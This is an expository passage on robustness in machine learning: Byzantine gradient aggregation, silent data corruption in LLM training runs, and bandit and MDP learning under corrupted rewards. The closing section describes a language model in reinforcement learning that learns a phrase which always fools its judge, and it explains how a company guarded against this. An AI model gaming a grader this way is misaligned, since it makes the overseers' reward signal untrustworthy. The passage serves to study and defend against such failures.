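A crash does no harm if the system detects it and averages the other four reports. If the system counts the missing report as 0, the model takes a slightly smaller step. In Meta's system, a replica rejoining the run deliberately sends a zero gradient for one step while it copies the current parameters from the others, so that all the replicas end the step in the same state. In tests on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the final model, though training varied more along the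 way.

A report of one million is typical of a hardware error in a high-order bit. It ruins the mean but is easy to catch. A report of −4 stops learning altogether because it exactly cancels the other four reports, yet a monitor that rejected only reports more than five times the usual size would let it through. A worker would hardly ever send −4 by chance, but an opponent who knows the other reports can calculate it.

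The median stays at 1.0 whatever the fifth worker sends. More generally, it stays within the range of the healthy reports as long as they are in the majority. But when no worker is faulty and the reports scatter around the true gradient in a bell curve, the median of many reports has about 57% more variance than their mean, so the operator needs about 57% more workers for the same precision.

### When workers hold different data

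Using the median instead of the mean can do much more harm when non-faulty workers disagree because their data differ, as they do when hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Suppose three hospitals correctly report 1 and two correctly report −4. The mean is −1 but the median is 1, so the median moves the model in the wrong direction even though no worker is faulty.

A better rule can't remove this problem entirely. Suppose five workers report 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and at most one is faulty. If all five are healthy, the right answer is their average, 0. If the worker reporting −4 is faulty, the right answer is the average of the other four, 1. The reports are the same in both cases, so any answer based on them will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one case. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a general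 limit in a similar way, by constructing two training problems that have different solutions but look identical after robust aggregation, which combines the reports by a rule that resists faulty ones.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) calculates the error that remains however long training continues. It is of the order of

κG² / (1 − κB²).

Here κ measures how far faulty workers can pull the aggregation rule away from the healthy average, relative to how much the healthy reports differ. G measures the disagreement between healthy workers that remains when the overall gradient is zero, and B measures the disagreement that grows with the overall gradient. The study proves that the bound is tight, meaning that some rule with this κ produces an error of this size.

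It also quotes a minimum error from 2023 that applies to every distributed algorithm. With b Byzantine workers out of n, the minimum is of the order of

bG² / (n − (2 + B²)b).

With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, this is G²/8 if B² = 0 and G²/4 if B² = 4. At B² = 8 the denominator is zero, so no algorithm can guarantee a finite error, even though 90% of the workers are healthy.

If G is zero, both expressions are zero. The penalty for robust aggregation is therefore smallest when one company shuffles its data and distributes it evenly among its own machines, where Byzantine workers are also least likely. The penalty is largest when many independent organisations contribute different data, which is also when one of them might have a reason to cheat.

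An operator who expects only random faults can use more information. If faults are rare and unusual data are common, the −4 is probably genuine and she should keep it. She can also ask another machine to repeat the calculation or look at what the same worker reported before. A Byzantine worker could have prepared for the check of past reports by reporting −4 from the start.

### Silent corruption in language-model training

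Silent corruption now occurs regularly in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's report that it caused six interruptions in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical problems. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

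No one causes these faults deliberately, but a defective chip may repeatedly produce errors under the same conditions, so the errors are not independent and need not average out. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) classifies silent corruption as an "implicit" failure, meaning one without a clear signal of where the fault lies.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the training loss, which is the model's average error on its training text and the usual sign of trouble, could stay about the same while the parameters drifted away from their correct values. An operator who watches only the loss would then miss the fault, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

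Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed three kinds of damage: invalid numbers that spread through the model, brief spikes in the loss or gradient, and lasting changes in the parameters. They built a detector that looks for suspicious parameter updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the step works well if the error is temporary. A permanently defective chip may repeat the error, so Meta's engineers run the same calculation on many servers and look for the one whose result differs.

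Where an error occurs also matters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the forward pass, in which the model processes text, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient. In the forward pass, errors did lasting harm when they affected the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In the backward pass, the harm depended mostly on the size of the numbers involved rather than on where the error occurred.

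Xia and colleagues therefore repeat only the query and key calculations, monitor one other quantity and rescale the gradients. This added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time, and two small models trained almost as if no faults had occurred, even when the researchers injected many. Selective protection makes sense against hardware faults, which don't move to the unprotected calculations, but an opponent who had read the paper would attack those calculations instead.

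### Learning from false rewards

Faults in the rewards can mislead a learner even if every machine works. The simplest model for this is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K actions and sees the reward for that action only. For example, a website might choose which of two advertisements to show and see whether the visitor clicks. The learner's regret is the total reward the best single action would have earned over all T rounds, minus the total reward the learner earned.

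In a stochastic bandit, each action's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. If one of two actions is worse by Δ per round, it takes about 1/Δ² trials to notice, and each trial costs Δ. The cost is therefore about 1/Δ, and a further factor of log T keeps the risk of a wrong conclusion small over the whole run. Good algorithms thus have a regret of the order of

(log T)/Δ

for each inferior action. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent sets the rewards in every round, and the best guarantee is of the order of √(KT). With two advertisements, a million visitors and Δ = 0.1, these formulas give regrets of 138 and 1,414 clicks, ignoring constants.

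A learner designed for random rewards can do far worse against an opponent who sets them. Suppose it chooses between two actions by always picking the one with the better record, with some allowance for uncertainty, and never randomises. The opponent can predict each choice and give that action a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Over T rounds the learner earns nothing, while always picking one of the two actions would have earned at least T/2.

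An opponent facing a learner that randomises well may do best by drawing the rewards at random from fixed distributions and making one action better by only about √(K/T) per round. That advantage is too small to detect in T rounds. Most of the difference between the two formulas therefore comes from assuming a clear gap between the actions, which a planner can't assume if someone else sets the rewards.

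### Algorithms for chance and opposition

In 2012, Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins showed that a bandit learner doesn't have to know in advance whether its rewards are random or chosen by an opponent. Their algorithm starts by assuming they are random and keeps testing whether the observations fit. If they don't, it switches to an algorithm designed for an opponent. Its regret over T rounds grows like a power of log T if the rewards are random and roughly like √T if an opponent chooses them. The switch is permanent, so a short burst of false clicks can leave the learner using the more cautious algorithm for good.

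Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin found a method in 2019 that needs no test. Let L_i be the estimated total loss from action i after t rounds, where a loss is a missed reward. The learner sees only the losses of actions it chose, so it divides each one by the probability of having chosen that action, as in importance sampling. It then chooses action i with probability

p_i = t/(L_i − x)²,

where x is the number below all the L_i that makes the probabilities add up to one.

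If the second of two actions is worse by Δ in every round, the gap between their total rewards after t rounds is about Δt, and the learner eventually picks the worse action with probability about 1/(Δ²t). With Δ = 0.1, this probability is about one in a thousand after 100,000 rounds. Round t then adds about 1/(Δt) to the expected regret, which grows to about (log T)/Δ over T rounds, the best possible rate for random rewards. If an opponent keeps the totals close together, the probabilities also stay close, so the opponent can't predict which action the learner will choose. Zimmert and Seldin proved that the regret with K actions is then at most on the order of √(KT).

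Such an algorithm would suit the two-part machine with a repair crew. In the long run, it would earn about as much as Zhang's learner if the faults are random, and guarantee about as much as minimax-Q if a saboteur takes over. The controller wouldn't have to decide beforehand which of the two she faces.

Feedback is often partly random and partly controlled by an opponent, for instance when most clicks are genuine but a competitor fakes some. In 2018, Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme introduced a model of this in which rewards are random, but an opponent may alter them by a total of up to C. This limit works like a deviation budget, except that the learner doesn't know it.

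Their algorithm runs several copies of a procedure that discards actions once they look clearly worse. The first copy learns from about half of the rounds, the next from a quarter, and so on. The opponent must alter a reward before knowing which copy will use it, so a copy that learns from one round in C receives only about one unit of corruption. This slow copy is reliable, and when it discards an action, all the faster copies must discard it too. The regret bound grows in proportion to C.

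Zimmert and Seldin's rule has a better regret bound, on the order of U + √(UC), where U is the bound without corruption. The table shows this bound for the two advertisements with a million visitors and Δ = 0.1, again ignoring constants.

| Total corruption C, in clicks | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 138 |
| 100 | 256 |
| 1,000 | 510 |
| 10,000 | 1,314 |
| No limit | 1,414 |

Altering 1% of the clicks thus brings the bound close to that for an unlimited opponent. The table also counts altered clicks as real. If the website cares only about real clicks, its regret can be higher by an amount on the order of C, which for 10,000 altered clicks is more than everything else in the table.

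### Corruption in Markov decision processes

Researchers have since extended these results to MDPs that restart after a fixed number of periods. T is now the number of these episodes, and the learner competes with the best fixed policy. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) traces this work to Jin and Luo in 2020. When the transition probabilities are fixed, a single algorithm can achieve a regret of about √T if an opponent chooses the rewards and about log² T if the rewards are random, according to *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

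*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) covers a learner who doesn't know the transition probabilities and whose random rewards an opponent corrupts by a total of C. The bound is again U + √(UC), plus a smaller term, with

U = H²S⁴A (log² T)/Δ

for S states, A actions, episodes of H periods and a smallest gap Δ between the best action and the others.

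The bound U grows slowly with T, but it is large. With ten states, two actions, ten periods and Δ = 0.1, U is about 3.8 billion after a million episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can't lose more than 10 million in that time whatever it does. Ignoring constants, U exceeds the largest possible loss, and so isn't useful, until about 850 million episodes have passed.

An opponent who can also alter the transitions is more dangerous, because one change can send the learner into a bad state for the rest of the episode. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a regret bound of order √T + C_L + C_P, where C_L and C_P are the total corruption of the losses and of the transitions. It also cites a proof that no algorithm can do better in general. If the opponent makes even a small change in every episode, C_P grows in proportion to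 T, and so does the regret.

If the opponent completely controls the transitions, the best possible regret is of the order of √((SA)^H T) when the learner competes with policies that may use the whole history. For five states, two actions and ten periods, (SA)^H is ten billion, so the average regret per episode falls below 1 only after more than ten billion episodes. As with saving, the planner has to limit the opponent to get a useful guarantee, but here the planner can limit what the opponent controls as well as how much he changes.

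### When training finds the faults in the rewards

In all of these models, corruption comes from outside the learner. But when companies train language models by reinforcement learning, the learner's own behaviour can turn a harmless error in the rewards into a harmful one. Reflection AI used a second model, called a judge, to grade work that has no simple automatic test, such as reports and spreadsheets. If a judge wrongly accepts a random 1% of bad answers, a bad answer gets an average reward of 0.01 and a good one close to 1, so the model still learns to give good answers.

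Now suppose the same 1% of bad answers all contain a phrase that always fools the judge. Training rewards whatever earns a high grade, so a model that happens to use the phrase will learn to use it more often. The judge's error rate on bad answers then rises from 1% towards 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed and nobody has attacked it. By definition, these errors are no longer random failures, because their frequency now depends on what the learner does.

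Reflection AI prepared for this much as it would for an opponent. Before training, it had other models, some with access to the grading rules, look for ways to earn credit without doing the task. During training, a separate judge checked how the model had earned its grade and gave zero reward when it found a trick. When a judge reviewed answers that had already passed automatic tests, the company could also set the system to fail an answer if the judge didn't respond after several attempts. This rejects some good answers when the judge breaks down by chance. Passing those answers would have been harmless if the breakdowns were random, but it would also have rewarded the model for any answer that made the judge break down.
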